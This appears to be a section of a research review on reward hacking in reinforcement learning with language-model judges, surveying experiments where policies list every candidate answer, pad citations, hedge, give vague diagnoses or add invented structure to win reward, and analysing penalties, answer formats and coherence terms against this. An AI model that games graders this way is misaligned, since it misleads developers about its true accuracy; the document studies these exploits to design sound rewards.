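In ordinary training runs, it is hard to tell which of a judge's flaws a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a flaw themselves. One language model scored each reply against the rubric, and a second checked for a particular feature, which earned the reply a bonus of 0.5. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed layout. The researchers tested each feature on an instruction-following dataset and a health-question dataset, using a policy with 4 billion parameters.

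The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings. The total reward kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell. After training with the self-praise bonus on health questions, the policy scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 after training without a bonus and 42.8 before training. In the other two settings, the policy may have produced the rewarded feature too rarely for training to reinforce it.

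Exploitation began between step 68 and step 478. On both datasets, it began earlier when the rewarded feature had tended to appear in good replies during the first 60 steps, presumably because ordinary training was already reinforcing it. After that, the exploit seemed to grow faster when the policy could produce the feature more easily. The layout exploit grew most slowly, and the untrained policy produced the rewarded layout only 66 percent of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95 percent for the rewarded words, blessings and self-praise.

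If the same holds for listing, a rubric that gives credit for mentions would favour it, because answers that name more candidates already tend to meet more criteria, and any language model can write a list. However, none of the four bonuses rewarded listing. The researchers also built the preferences in, so the study cannot show how common such preferences are in real judges.

### Enumeration under a programmatic checker

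The studies above used language models as judges. Two others used programs, which makes it possible to know exactly what the grader checked.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) examines the inductive-logic shortcut mentioned earlier, in which models write out labels instead of finding a rule. The examples are trains that go east or west, and a valid rule might be that a train goes east if it has a red car. In one task, GPT-5-mini listed the eastbound trains by name. The checker accepts that answer, and it also accepts GPT-5's answer to another task, which looked like a rule but said that a train goes east if it has this particular car, or that one, and so on.

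Helff and colleagues exposed the shortcut by renaming the trains and cars and checking the same output again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. Models trained with automatically checked rewards, including the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, produced such lists, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral produced none. The ten easier levels of the test had 40 cases, and the ten harder levels had 458. GPT-5-mini went from no cases at low reasoning effort to 32 at medium and 84 at high.

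These model families differ in many ways besides their training rewards, so a controlled experiment provides more convincing evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of one model with the same procedure but different checkers. With the ordinary checker, the reward and the score after renaming diverged partway through training, and the gap kept widening. With a checker that renamed the objects first, the gap stayed near zero.

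The increase on harder tasks fits the earlier calculation for listing, although these models were not hedging between rival answers.

### An exact test of citing too much

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studies a case closer to listing, using a task in which the true reward of every rollout can be calculated. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's request based on ten features, such as the user's role, the destination and whether the message contains personal data. The policy model has to explain the decision in a few sentences, and a program then extracts the features that the explanation cites.

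There are only 124,416 possible combinations of features, so the researchers could check all of them. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the decision, whatever the other features are. It is minimal if no feature can be dropped. The exact reward combines precision *P*, the share of cited features that belong to some minimal set, with recall *Q*, the largest share of any one minimal set that the explanation covers:

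$$r^* = \frac{2PQ}{P+Q}$$

Small deductions apply for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision.

Arunkumar and colleagues then trained policies with flawed versions of this reward. One version scored only whether the cited features were sufficient. An explanation that cites every feature is always sufficient, and irrelevant features don't lower the score, so a policy that can't reliably identify the relevant ones can raise its score by citing more. In one rollout late in training, the explanation cited eight features, three of them relevant. The sufficiency check scored it 1.00, but its true reward was 0.55, based on a precision of 0.375 and full recall.

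The policy started with a true reward of 0.731 on rule sets it had not trained on. After 150 steps with the exact reward, it reached 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. With the sufficiency check, the true reward fell to 0.667 and 0.639, although the check's score was 0.940 in the first of these runs. The number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second, even though the explanations used fewer words.

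Another flawed reward measured recall but ignored precision, as a judge does when it accepts any list that contains the reference answer. The list of five pump causes has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.2. The result was similar, with a reported reward of 0.974 and a true reward of 0.692. This is the closest exact test of listing so far, though the policy was adding irrelevant reasons for a known decision, not choosing between rival answers.

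In ten further runs with different software, models and settings, training with the sufficiency check always produced a lower true reward than exact training, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. But the reduction was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs, and Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain why it was smaller.

The model trained on the sufficiency check still cited nearly everything when tested on five real access policies with unfamiliar features. This gave it a recall of 0.965, against 0.800 for the original model. Its combined score, which averages precision and recall, was the highest of the six models tested, although the differences in that score were within the margin of error. A model can therefore pad its citations and still get a high combined score.

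One run used a language model as the judge, with no measurable harm. The true reward ended at 0.865, compared with an average of 0.871 for the exact reward. However, the judge, a Claude Haiku model, only identified which features each explanation cited, and the formula still deducted credit for irrelevant ones. The judge never had to decide whether an explanation that cited too much should pass.

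## Rewards that charge for extra answers and formats that allow only one

A more reliable judge reduces the reward a model can get by listing answers, but developers can also change how they score a list that the judge accepts. They can subtract points for each extra answer or require a format that allows only one.

### A flat charge per extra answer

Suppose the judge accepts any list that contains the true cause, and the reward falls by a fixed amount *c* for every answer after the first, whether or not the list passes. The expected reward for naming the *k* most likely causes is then

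$$S(k) - c\,(k-1)$$

Adding an answer raises the expected reward only if the answer's probability is greater than *c*. The results for the pump question are as follows.

| Causes named | No charge | Charge of 0.20 | Charge of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.20 | −0.20 |

With a charge of 0.20, the misaligned shaft is still worth adding because its probability is 0.25, but the loose bolts, at 0.15, are not, so two answers are best. Any charge above 0.25 makes a single answer best. The developer doesn't know the policy's probabilities on each question, but a charge of 0.50 is always enough because the second most likely answer can't have a probability above one half. At worst, when there are only two candidates and they are equally likely, naming one or both gives the same expected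 reward.

The penalty for extra answers can be smaller if the judge already rejects some lists. With the invented acceptance rates used earlier, listing a second cause raises the expected reward by 0.12 on both the pump question and the harder question with five equally likely causes. Any penalty above 0.12 would therefore make a single answer best on both.

A penalty for each extra answer can also move training away from listing, even when every rollout lists several answers and earns the same correctness reward. A rollout that leaves out one unlikely cause and still passes now scores higher than the rest. If only one rollout does this, its advantage is +2.65 whether the penalty is 0.01 or 0.50, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

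Penalizing extra answers requires counting them. A program can do this if the policy writes them in a marked list, but in ordinary prose a judge has to decide whether "bearing wear, probably from a misaligned shaft" names one cause or two. A vague answer also counts as one answer, however many causes it covers. "A fault in the pump's drive system or its fittings" would incur no penalty, so penalizing lists without checking for vagueness could lead the policy to give vague answers instead.

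### A reward for ranked diagnoses

*Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* describes a training run in which both problems had to be addressed. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the judge was a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. The 959 training cases came from a Chinese teaching website for pathologists and the *Chinese Journal of Pathology*.

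Each diagnosis has two stages. In the initial stage, the policy reads the patient's history and a description of the tissue under the microscope, gives up to ten possible diagnoses with the most likely first, and requests further tests. In the follow-up stage, it receives test results and names a final diagnosis. The policy is supposed to list possibilities in the initial stage because pathologists do so too, and the reward has to favor a short, well-ordered list over a long one.

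Models exploited the reward in two ways. They added rare diseases to every case, since one of them would occasionally be right. They also gave vague diagnoses that matched many diseases, which the judge tended to accept. The paper does not report how often either happened.

The main part of the reward depends on where the true diagnosis appears. If it is at position *i* in a list of *n*, the policy earns

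$$R_d = \frac{e^{-i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-j/\tau}}$$

and if it is missing, the policy earns 0. The setting τ controls how steeply the reward falls from one position to the next. When τ is very small, only the top position earns anything, and when τ is very large, every position earns about 1/*n*. The researchers used 0.8 for cases with only the initial information and 1.5 for cases with test results.

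The rewards for the *n* positions always add up to 1, so the expected reward is a weighted average of the probabilities of the listed diagnoses, which cannot exceed the largest of them. Naming only the most likely diagnosis therefore gives at least as high an expected reward as any list, whatever probabilities the policy assigns, and the developer doesn't have to choose a penalty for extra answers. The formula gives these expected rewards for the pump question, with causes listed from most to least likely.

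| Causes named | τ = 0.8 | τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.367 | 0.349 |
| 3 | 0.354 | 0.320 |
| 4 | 0.350 | 0.305 |
| 5 | 0.348 | 0.298 |

At the lower setting, most of the drop in reward comes from adding the second diagnosis, and later additions barely lower it. When the top diagnosis is correct, a list of five gets 0.715 and a list of ten gets 0.713. At the higher setting, going from five to ten lowers the reward from 0.505 to 0.487. If all the diagnoses are equally likely, the average reward is the same for a list of any length, so the formula doesn't discourage listing at all on the hard questions where listing gains most.

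GRPO can also favor a list whose expected reward is lower than a single answer's. Suppose seven rollouts name only the bearing, and the eighth lists all five causes at the lower setting. If the bearing is at fault, the list earns 0.715, the others earn 1, and the list's advantage is −2.65. If any other cause is the true one, the list earns between 0.005 and 0.205 and the others earn nothing. Even then the list's advantage is +2.65, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is also small. The list gets the higher reward 60 percent of the time, so its average advantage is +0.53, even though its expected reward is 0.348 and the bearing's is 0.40.

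A flat charge of 0.20 has the same weakness, because the complete list keeps a reward of 0.20 on every question. With a charge above 0.25, the complete list scores below zero even when it passes, so it always loses to the seven rollouts that name the bearing. Some shorter lists can still have a slight advantage over those rollouts at 0.30, but at 0.50 every list has a negative average advantage.

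### Catching impossible and vague diagnoses

The pathology researchers supplemented the ranking formula with a check they call conflict detection. They told the judge to look for diagnoses that clearly contradict the true one, such as testicular cancer when the patient has ovarian cancer, and for diseases that don't exist. One such entry cancels the credit for the whole list and subtracts 0.3.

This rule probably discourages long lists more than the ranking formula does. On the pump question at the lower setting, adding five worthless entries to the list of five causes lowers the expected reward by only 0.0007. If those entries carry a 1 percent risk of triggering the penalty, the expected loss is about 0.0065, nearly ten times as much. The rule works only if the judge detects the contradiction, and a disease that is merely improbable would not trigger it.

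To catch vague answers, the researchers used diagnoses known to be wrong. Many published cases list the diseases the pathologists considered, so the judge can compare each of the policy's answers with that list as well as with the true diagnosis. An answer that fits most of the listed diseases is rejected as too vague, and the policy gets the same 0.3 penalty. In the pump example, "a fault in the drive system or its fittings" would fit the worn bearing and the loose bolts as well as the misaligned shaft, while "a misaligned shaft" would fit only the true cause.

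This turns a difficult judgment about how specific an answer should be into a series of simpler comparisons. However, someone has to supply the wrong answers, and only 384 of the 959 training cases came with a list of them.

The judge also had to report the position of the correct diagnosis and the total number of entries. The researchers tried a judge with 7 billion parameters. It needed nearly half the resources, but it made severe counting errors and wrong judgments. They kept the larger judge, although it occupied four of their eight graphics processors throughout a run of about 40 hours.

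### How much the lists shrank

The researchers compared their reward with an all-or-nothing version that gave 1 if the list contained the true diagnosis anywhere and 0 otherwise. They also tried the ranking formula with the same value of τ for both kinds of case.

| Reward | True diagnosis in initial list | Correct final diagnosis | Average length of initial list |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 62.4% | 31.4% | 9.56 |
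| τ = 0.8 throughout | 65.2% | 32.5% | 8.66 |
| τ = 1.5 throughout | 57.2% | 31.6% | 7.25 |
| τ = 0.8, then 1.5 | 64.8% | 38.2% | 7.39 |

This is the most direct measurement of how a reward affects the number of candidate answers a policy gives an LLM judge. With the all-or-nothing reward, the policy listed almost all of the ten diagnoses it was allowed. The researchers don't report the list length before training, so it is unclear from the table how much of this came from the reward and how much from the prompt, which invited up to ten.

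The ranking formula shortened the lists by between 0.9 and 2.3 entries, but they stayed far from the single answer that would maximize the expected reward. One reason may be that extra entries barely reduced the reward at the lower setting, and another may be GRPO's tendency to favor occasional small rewards. Judging by the table, training on one kind of question also affects others. Raising τ from 0.8 only for cases with test results shortened the initial lists from 8.66 entries to 7.39, although the reward for those lists had not changed.

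The researchers did not train a policy without the 0.3 penalty, so the contribution of conflict detection and the vagueness check is unknown. Two cases in the paper's appendix suggest that those rules left a lot of padding. In one, about a growth on an elderly woman's eyelid, the trained policy listed ten diagnoses but missed the correct one, Kaposi sarcoma. Eight of the ten began with "metastatic", including "metastatic tumor" and "metastatic lipoma", although lipomas are benign and do not spread.

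In that case, the policy still reached the right final diagnosis despite its vague initial answer, because the simulator that supplied test results had access to the true diagnosis. The policy requested molecular testing in general terms, and the simulator returned a positive result for the virus that causes Kaposi sarcoma.

The policy's rank among other models depends on whether the measure gives credit for lists. Three other language models judged nine models on 386 test cases. The trained policy ranked first on whether the initial list contained the true diagnosis, with 64.8 percent, but sixth on the final diagnosis, with 38.2 percent against 48.9 for the best model. The five models that overtook it were all at least four times as large, so their lead may reflect greater knowledge. Still, the initial measure does not penalize long lists, and the judges were told to accept "a close approximation"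 of the true diagnosis, without the vagueness check used in training.

### Charging for hedged phrases

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) penalizes uncommitted wording instead of counting answers. It trains a 32-billion-parameter model to write detailed image captions, using Gemini 3 Pro Preview as the judge. The judge compares the caption with a reference caption, lists the differences, and checks each one against the image. The reward depends on the number and severity of the mistakes it finds.

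A policy can avoid mistakes under such a judge by writing "possibly a dog" or "a dog or a fox". The judge's instructions count this as an error when the image clearly shows which it is, but allow it when the image is ambiguous. As a second defense, a program counts phrases of this kind and lowers the reward:

$$R \leftarrow R \cdot \exp\bigl(-0.1 \cdot \max(0,\; n_{\mathrm{amb}} - n_{\mathrm{free}})\bigr)$$

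Here $n_{\mathrm{amb}}$ is the number of hedged phrases the program finds. It looks for words such as "perhaps" and "appears", approximations such as "roughly", alternatives joined by "or", and admissions such as "hard to tell". The free quota, $n_{\mathrm{free}}$, is one phrase for every full 90 words. One phrase over the quota multiplies the reward by 0.905, two by 0.819 and five by 0.607.

The trained policy's captions contained 1.75 hedged phrases per 100 words without the penalty and 0.89 with it. For a 200-word caption, that is a drop from about 3.5 phrases to 1.8, and the quota for that length is 2. On average, the policy seems to hedge about as much as it can before the penalty applies.

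The side effects on accuracy were small and mixed. In runs that weighted errors the same way, false details per caption fell from an average of 1.60 without the penalty to 1.52 with it, while missing facts rose from 0.76 to 0.80. On a larger set of 3,000 images, the number of errors beyond those in the reference captions rose from 0.52 to 0.68.

A quota that grows with length can reward padding. A 170-word caption is allowed one free phrase, so if it contains three, it exceeds the quota by two and keeps 81.9 percent of its reward. Adding ten words raises the quota to two phrases and the share kept to 90.5 percent. At 270 words, the caption keeps its full reward. Padding is risky because new claims may be wrong and the judge is instructed to count repetition as an error. But *ClaimDiff-RL* does not report caption lengths with and without the penalty, so it is unclear whether the policy padded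 its captions to gain free phrases. A fixed quota would avoid the problem for short factual questions, where a good answer needs few words.

The formula would do little to discourage listing in the pump example. The program would probably count "the bearing, the shaft, the bolts, the impeller or the controller" as one phrase, and it would not count the same list joined by "and". With no free quota, the "or" list would still earn 0.905, compared with 0.40 for naming the bearing. Even a list of two causes would need five phrases over the quota before its expected reward fell below that of the single answer.

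The same reward also has a rule for captions that commit to very little. If the judge finds no difference between the caption and the reference, there are no errors to count, and a simple formula would give full marks. A short caption that claims almost nothing could then score very well, so the researchers give a neutral reward whenever the judge finds no difference.

Penalizing false content more heavily can also increase omissions. When all errors counted equally, captions contained an average of 2.18 false details and omitted 0.49 important facts. When the most serious errors counted double and medium ones one and a half times as much, false details fell to 1.32 but omissions rose to 0.92. Omissions make a caption worse because it needs many correct details, but when a question has only one answer, the developer wants the model to leave out rival answers.

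### One marked final answer

A format term is meant to remove the list before the judge reads the reply. The policy may reason at any length, but the judge sees only what the policy puts in a marked place, such as a box or a pair of tags.

Clay and colleagues used a film-quotation task that rewarded any output containing the quotation, so they added a length penalty to stop the models from rambling. In their mathematics task, they scored only the final extracted answer, and they describe no length penalty for that reward.

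Extraction also leaves the policy free to discuss alternatives. In another case from the pathology study, the trained policy ended its follow-up reasoning with six diagnoses still under consideration, then put only hepatocellular carcinoma, a liver cancer, in the box. A judge reading only the box can check that one diagnosis, which was correct in this case, without having to decide whether the six diagnoses in the full reply amount to an answer.

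The developer has to decide how to score a reply with no marker. If the whole reply goes to the judge, so that a good answer doesn't fail over a missing marker, the policy can leave out the marker whenever a list would score better. If the judge accepts half of all complete lists, an unmarked list earns 0.50 on the pump question, more than the 0.40 for a marked single answer. In the pathology study, a badly presented answer loses all other credit and a further 0.5 for each violation, so the policy can't gain by leaving out the marker. The −0.5 that Ma and colleagues give for a missing answer has the same effect.

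The policy can also put several answers inside the marker, and extraction keeps them all. If the answer must be a single letter or number, a program can reject anything else. Free text is harder to check, because a single correct answer may contain the word "and" or a comma, as in "2,4-dinitrophenol". A developer could ask the judge to count the answers before comparing them with the reference, as the pathology judge does, but then enforcing the format depends on the judge counting correctly.

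A penalty partly makes up for that unreliability. Suppose the judge catches only some of the lists placed inside the marker, and any list it misses passes if it contains the correct answer. If a caught list earns 0, then, as before, a single answer is better only if the judge catches more than 60 percent of complete lists on the pump question and 80 percent on the harder one. If a caught list earns −0.5, these thresholds fall to 40 and 53 percent.

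No format can prevent a vague answer, which fits inside the marker as easily as a specific one.

### Format penalties in a medical experiment

In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025) tested penalties for breaking a required format. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 multiple-choice medical questions. Each reply had to put its reasoning in one marked section and a single letter in another. The penalties were meant to stop the models from stating the answer in the reasoning section without any reasoning, or from writing the reasoning before that section.

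Their reward is 1 for a correct answer in the correct format, 0 for a wrong answer in the correct format, and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The published formula does not cover a correct answer in the wrong format. Two penalties reduce the total. The first applies when the reasoning section closely resembles stock phrases such as "the correct answer is", and equals 0.5 times the similarity score from a model that compares the meanings of sentences. The second is a fixed amount, multiplied by 0.3, for writing too many words before the reasoning section.

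In a test with different thresholds for these penalties, 13 percent of replies broke the format without the new reward, and 2 percent did with it. Almost all of the improvement came from putting the reasoning in the right place. At most 1 percent of replies gave a premature answer even without the penalty, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether that penalty works.

The effect was less consistent on unfamiliar questions. The comparison below is between models trained with the ordinary reward and with the composite one.

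| Model and test | Format broken, ordinary reward | Format broken, composite reward | Accuracy, ordinary reward | Accuracy, composite reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, familiar type of question | 11% | 6% | 41% | 42% |
| Llama, unfamiliar type | 32% | 36% | 20% | 15% |
| Qwen, familiar type | 23% | 5% | 34% | 40% |
| Qwen, unfamiliar type | 45% | 20% | 19% | 19% |

Each test had only 200 questions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Bin Tarek and Beheshti measured violations with the same phrase comparison and word count that they used in the reward, so a policy that learned to reword its shortcuts to avoid detection would have scored as well as one that stopped taking them. In a separate survey, 15 people preferred the trained Llama model's replies to those of the original model more than five times as often as the reverse. That comparison cannot separate the effect of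 the penalties from that of the rest of the training.

The experiment is indirect evidence about listing, because the policy had to choose one of four letters and neither penalty was for naming more than one. It suggests that small penalties can teach a model to follow a format on the kind of question it trained on, but the Llama result gives reason to doubt that the model will always follow it on other kinds.

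### When a failed list costs nothing

The charge of 0.20 at the start of this section applies to every list, including those that leave out the true cause. If the developer sets all negative rewards to zero, a list that fails earns the same as a single wrong answer, and only successful lists pay. The expected reward becomes

$$S(k)\cdot\max\bigl(0,\;1-c\,(k-1)\bigr)$$

On the pump question with a charge of 0.20, the floor raises the expected reward for two causes from 0.45 to 0.52 and for three from 0.40 to 0.48. A single answer still earns 0.40, and the charge has to exceed about 0.38 instead of 0.25 to make it the best choice. On the harder question with five equally likely causes, the required charge rises from 0.20 to 0.50, because most short lists fail there and the floor cancels the charge when they do. A charge of 0.50 is still enough for any set of probabilities, which is another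 reason to prefer it to a smaller one.

A reward can have the same weakness without an explicit floor. The multiplier in *ClaimDiff-RL* cannot lower a reward that is already zero. In the pathology formula, a list that misses the true diagnosis earns 0 whether it has two entries or ten, unless the judge flags an entry.

The floor also removes the training signal from groups in which every rollout fails. Suppose four rollouts each name one wrong cause and four each name two. With the floor, all eight score 0 and the policy learns nothing from them. Without it, the two-cause answers score −0.20, so each single answer gets an advantage of +1 and each two-cause answer gets −1. The policy can learn to give a single answer even on questions it cannot yet answer correctly.

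## Coherence terms and how they reduce listing

Penalizing extra answers requires a way to count them, and having the policy mark its final answer helps only if it marks just one. A coherence term instead uses a judge's rating of how well the reply holds together, on the theory that a reply blaming five parts for one fault should score badly. No published experiment appears to have measured the effect of adding a coherence term when a policy lists every answer to pass a correctness judge. The case for such terms rests on arithmetic and on experiments with related problems, and it depends on what the judge counts as coherent.

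### Three meanings of coherence

Coherence can mean that a reply's conclusions are consistent with each other. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) measures this across repeated answers by asking a model each of 175 questions 20 times and having a judge sort the 20 answers into mutually incompatible groups. A developer could sort the conclusions within a single reply the same way. The pump question asks for one cause, so a judge would sort "the bearing, the shaft, the bolts, the impeller and the controller" into five groups and "a worn bearing" into one.

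Coherence can also mean that the answer follows from the reasoning before it. *JPO* (2026) trains a model to predict the outcome of criminal cases and scores each step of the argument: whether the facts support the cited articles of law, whether the articles support the charge, and whether the sentence is in the usual range for that charge. If the model names no charge, the steps that depend on the charge get a score of 0, so the model cannot appear consistent by leaving it out.

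A list can score well on this kind of test. If the policy's reasoning leaves five causes open, it supports the conclusion "one of these five" but not "a worn bearing". In general, the less a conclusion claims, the easier it is to support. Any argument that establishes a worn bearing also establishes "the bearing or the shaft" and "a fault in the drive system".

Finally, coherence can mean readability. The judge in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) scores coherence from 0 to 100 and is told not to consider whether the answer is correct or logical, so a clearly written list of five causes should score near the top.

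Many grading prompts combine these meanings of coherence in one score. *TrustJudge* (2025) asks for a single mark that covers logical flow, structure, consistency of argument and readability, so a tidy list could lose points for inconsistency and regain them for layout. The rubric in *Model vs. User* (2026) includes internal consistency but also places short, well-formed replies in the top band. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) comes closer to what a developer would need to reduce listing. Under its prompt, a false answer can count as coherent and internal contradictions can lower the score, but the judge decides by how much.

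A list of rival conclusions violates only one of the three meanings, consistency between conclusions, and only when it asserts them all. If the same five causes are joined by "or", they make one claim that contradicts nothing. The judge in *Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents* (2026) accepts a research report that contains the correct answer anywhere, unless the report also contradicts that answer. Read literally, this rule allows an "or" list. Conflict detection in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* avoids the problem by comparing each diagnosis with the true one instead of with the policy's other diagnoses.

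### Adding, multiplying or setting a threshold

Suppose the coherence judge does test for consistency between conclusions and returns a score *h* from 0 to 1. The developer can combine it with the correctness credit *C* in three ways:

$$R_{\text{add}} = C + w\,h \qquad R_{\text{mult}} = C\,h \qquad R_{\text{thr}} = \begin{cases} C & \text{if } h \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*OS-Oracle* (2025) trains a model to criticise the actions of computer-using agents. Its reward is a weighted sum of accuracy, format and a score for whether the model's verdict matches its stated reasons. *MOCC-R1* (2026), which trains a model to write counsellors' replies, multiplies its reward terms instead, because an added bonus could over-reward a coherent reply of poor quality. *AdaGuard* (2026), which trains a model to check whether text complies with safety policies, uses a threshold for some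 format faults. Output that a program cannot parse, or that runs far too long, gets a fixed penalty whatever its other format scores.

For the pump question, assume again that the correctness judge accepts any list containing the true cause. Assume also that the coherence score is 1 divided by the number of incompatible conclusions, so the complete list scores 0.2. The expected rewards are then as follows.

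| Causes named | Credit | Coherence | Added, *w* = 0.5 | Added, *w* = 1 | Multiplied | Threshold of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.15 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 1.13 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

If the coherence term is added to the correctness reward with weight *w*, a single answer earns 0.40 + *w* and the complete list earns 1.00 + 0.2*w*, so the single answer scores higher only if the weight is above 0.75. On the harder question, with five equally likely causes, the weight has to be above 1. At a weight of 1, no list can score higher than the best single answer, because that answer is at least as probable as the average answer on the list, but coherence then counts for as much as being right. On the harder question,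 a policy that guesses one cause would earn 1.20 on average at this weight, of which 1.00 is for coherence. A well-written reply that never gives an answer would also earn 1.00.

Multiplying credit by the coherence score avoids this problem, since a reply without credit gets no reward. It also needs no weight to balance the two. Dividing a list's credit by the number of answers on it gives their average probability, which cannot exceed that of the most probable answer.

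With a threshold, the complete list earns nothing, but the threshold has to be high enough to exclude short lists too. At 0.4, a reply naming two causes passes and earns 0.65, more than any other reply. Under this scoring rule, any threshold above 0.5 excludes every list.

A real judge is most likely to be lenient on short lists. Suppose it deducts 0.2 for each extra cause, so that two causes score 0.8 and the complete list still scores 0.2. Under multiplication, two causes now earn 0.52, compared with 0.40 for one. With an added weight of 1, they earn 1.45, compared with 1.40 for one. They also pass any threshold up to 0.8. A developer who tested the judge only on complete lists would see no difference between the two scoring rules.

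Softening the multiplier has a similar drawback. *MOCC-R1* reduces the reward when the consistency score is low but always keeps at least a fraction α of it, which protects good replies from a harsh judge. If the multiplier rises linearly with the consistency score from α to 1, the complete list keeps 0.2 + 0.8α of its credit. On the pump question, the list then earns more than the single answer whenever α is above 0.25.

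### What GRPO does to the combined reward

Like the ranking formula for diagnoses, multiplication can lead GRPO to favour a list over a single answer with a higher expected reward. If seven rollouts in a group name only the bearing and one lists all five causes, the list always earns 0.2, so it scores higher than the others whenever the bearing is not at fault. Its average advantage is again +0.53, even though its expected reward is half that of the single answer.

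An added term with a weight of 1 gives the same result. When the bearing is not at fault, the list earns 1.2 and the seven wrong answers earn 1.0 each. The list scores below a wrong single answer, and so loses every time, only if the weight exceeds 1.25. A threshold that the list fails works better, giving the list an average advantage of −1.06. The list then loses to the bearing answer when the bearing is at fault and ties with it at zero when it is not.

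If the developer subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, the list's average advantage becomes −0.175, whether the coherence term is multiplied by the reward or added to it with a weight of 1.

*AdaGuard* instead normalises each part of the reward separately within the group before combining them, so that formatting cannot outweigh correctness just because its numbers are larger. In the pump group, all eight rollouts pass when the bearing is at fault, so the correctness part is zero. When the bearing is not at fault, the correctness part gives the list +2.65. The coherence part gives the list −2.65 in both cases. If coherence has a weight *v* relative to correctness, the list's average advantage is 2.65 × (0.60 − *v*), which is negative for any *v* above 0.60. The size of the coherence gap no longer matters, so a judge that gives the list 0.9 and the single answers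 1 has the same effect as one that gives the list 0.2, provided that it always scores the list lower.

### When the coherence judge makes mistakes

A coherence judge will make mistakes, just as judges that grade correctness do. It may give a complete list full marks, or give a good single answer the 0.2 that a list deserves. The table considers each kind of mistake separately and shows how often it can happen on the pump question before the complete list has the higher expected reward.

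| Combination | Lists rated fully coherent | Single answers rated incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| Added, *w* = 1 | 25% | 25% |
| Multiplied | 25% | 62.5% |
| Threshold of 0.6 | 40% | Any rate below 100% |

On this measure, the threshold tolerates both mistakes best. A single answer that is wrongly rejected earns nothing, but the list earns nothing either. Wrong rejections do slow learning, however. If the judge wrongly rejects 30 percent of committed answers, the policy loses the reward for 30 percent of its correct ones. On a hard question where one rollout in eight is right, the whole group may then earn no reward.

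Small fluctuations in the coherence score cause a different problem. Suppose all eight rollouts name the same correct cause, and the coherence judge's scores vary between 0.95 and 1.00 only because of noise. If coherence is added to correctness or multiplied by it, this noise is the only source of reward differences in the group, and GRPO scales those differences up to ordinary advantages. The policy then trains on noise. If all eight name the same wrong cause, multiplication gives them all zero reward and the group provides no training signal, but addition still trains on the noise. Normalising correctness and coherence separately extends the problem to groups where correctness differs. A threshold on the coherence score removes the fluctuations unless the scores fall close to it.

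A graded score also changes which questions the policy learns from. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a training run for a model of Indian languages that mixed questions graded by a judge with questions marked pass or fail. The software discarded groups of answers whose rewards were all equal. This removed 35 to 49 percent of the pass-or-fail groups and none of the judged ones, so training did not keep the intended 70-to-30 mixture. Adding a coherence score to a reward could have a similar effect, because differences in coherence would keep a group in training even if the policy could learn nothing about correctness from it.

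That project also found that rewarding a side property can push it too far. A reward for the shortest reasoning drove its average length from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score improved. Its developers recommend penalising such a property when it leaves a permitted range and giving no reward for changes within that range. For coherence, this would mean penalising scores below some threshold and giving no bonus above it, so the policy could not gain extra reward for polish.

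Polished presentation can also mislead a correctness judge. In *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026), a policy trained against GPT-4o learned to write headings, bullet points and a section of invented "key context". On one question-answering test, 59 percent of its replies had such headings and 55 percent had the invented section, compared with at most 22 and 13 percent, respectively, in the other runs. The extra structure raised GPT-4o's scores without improving the answers. If the coherence term also measures readability, it can reward the same structure a second time.

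The policy will tend to find wording that both judges accept, though perhaps not immediately. Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns in some runs. In four of these runs, the pattern that the policy produced more often spread first, but in three of the four, the pattern that the judge accepted more often had replaced it by step 300. Similarly, a policy might begin with lists joined by "and" and move to "or" lists later if the coherence judge accepts more of those.

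*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) takes some simple precautions against judge errors. It samples its judge with very little randomness, requires scores in a fixed format, and gives zero reward when the format is wrong instead of guessing what the judge meant. These steps reduce random errors but not mistakes that the policy can learn to trigger.

### Listing and vagueness in training runs with a judge

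*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports behaviour close to listing under an LLM judge. The policy had to write a person's next line in a conversation, and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model judged the result. Among other tricks, the policy used parentheses to fit several possible lines into one reply. Better filters and a reward based on length stopped some of the simpler tricks, but the length reward led to new ones. The researchers did not try a coherence term. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use in training, so a stronger judge might have helped more than another reward term.

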